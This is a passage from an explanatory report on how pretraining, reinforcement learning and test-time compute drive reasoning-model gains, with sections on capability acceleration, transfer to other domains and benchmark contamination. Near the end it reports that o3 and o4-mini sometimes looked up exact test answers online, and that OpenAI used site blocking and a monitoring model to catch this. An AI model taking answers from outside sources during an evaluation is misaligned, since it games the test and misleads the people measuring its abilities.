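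Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more tokens had a larger g. Suppose g is 4 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning for a lightly pretrained model and 8 for one with more pretraining. A hundredfold increase then gains 8 points for the first and 16 for the second. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore interact much as training and length do, so their shares of the gain also depend on the order in which they are added.

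Shen and colleagues advise using most of a small compute budget for pretraining and raising the share for reinforcement learning as the budget grows. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best reinforcement learning share rose from 5% to 32%. Extrapolating with the formula, they estimate that the best share is about 20% for budgets at which a 50-million-parameter model is the best choice, and 28% for budgets that favor a 680-million-parameter model. This advice is for maximizing pass@1. For pass@16, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute, which fits the pass@k results from language models.

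The same two patterns appeared in mathematics, across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but it tests only one small model size. The straight-line formula also covers only the part of the curve before gains level off, and it has no term for test-time compute. The percentages therefore don't show how OpenAI or anyone else should divide the budget for a frontier model.

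Other controlled studies also find that post-training depends on skills learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic tasks and found real improvements in reasoning only where pretraining had already taught the basic skills. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that its 8B models needed a trillion tokens of pretraining before they began to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Short fine-tuning couldn't supply the missing skills, so the paper recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining.

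### Faster progress at the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found, in an analysis of data from September 2026, that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found a similar change in three of four measures, with a sudden jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models have only five attempts and no outside tools on that test, and there was also little earlier data for comparison.

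The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the acceleration, but not which part of them did, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and long chains of thought within a few months of one another. Tillman credits test-time scaling, but mainly through chains of thought that models learned by reinforcement learning, so this doesn't separate the effect of test-time compute from that of reinforcement learning either. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out.

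In November 2026, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*) and VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture in complexity theory (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Public sources don't attribute these results to any single factor.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Most of the benchmarks with large gains have answers that a program can check. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with ordinary ones across its collection of benchmarks, about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Areas with weak gains included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. Because the collection favors questions with definite answers, it probably overstates the benefit for everyday work.

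The bomb game in *Sanzaru* tests cooperation between players who know different things. Unlimited thinking nearly tripled the success rate, from 20.4% to 59.7%. With only 4,096 thinking tokens, teams ran out of time in 41 games instead of 75, but took wrong actions in 109 games instead of 97. Their actions became much more reliable only with unlimited thinking.

Transfer also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained for mathematics and found that those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost other abilities, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept or improved them much more often.

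Boizard and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning traces also depends on the size of the student model. When trained only on mathematics, the smallest student model scored 8.2% on general open-ended tasks if it learned from reasoning traces and 31.8% if it learned from ordinary answers. For the 14B model, the gap was only 1.6 points, and on general multiple-choice questions it scored higher with traces (90.3%) than with ordinary answers (81.5%). The lower scores on open-ended tasks came from the long traces rather than the subject, since training on ordinary answers to mathematics questions didn't cause them.

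### Contaminated benchmarks

If a model has seen a test's answers in training, its score overstates its ability. How this affects an estimated gain depends on what is being compared. Suppose a model solves 20% of new problems with thinking off and 60% with thinking on. Suppose it has also memorized the answers to a fifth of the test, which it can give without a chain of thought. Its measured scores are then 36% and 68%, so the benefit of thinking appears to be 32 points instead of 40.

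Comparing models of different ages can produce the opposite error and overstate the gain. If an older model solves 20% and has memorized nothing, while a newer reasoning model would solve 60% of new problems but has memorized a fifth of the test, the newer model scores 68%, and the apparent gain is 48 points instead of 40. Ho and Berg list contamination among the weaknesses of their estimate. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* adds that developers may tune later models more closely to well-known benchmarks, which would also exaggerate progress.

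Models with web access can find answers during the test. OpenAI noticed that o3 and o4-mini sometimes found exact answers online, for instance in blog posts that quoted sample problems. OpenAI blocked some websites, had another model inspect every attempt, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

Contamination can also make training look more effective than it is, which is one explanation for Qwen's gains from random rewards on MATH-500. New exams avoid the problem, but a single year's AIME has too few questions to measure modest gains.
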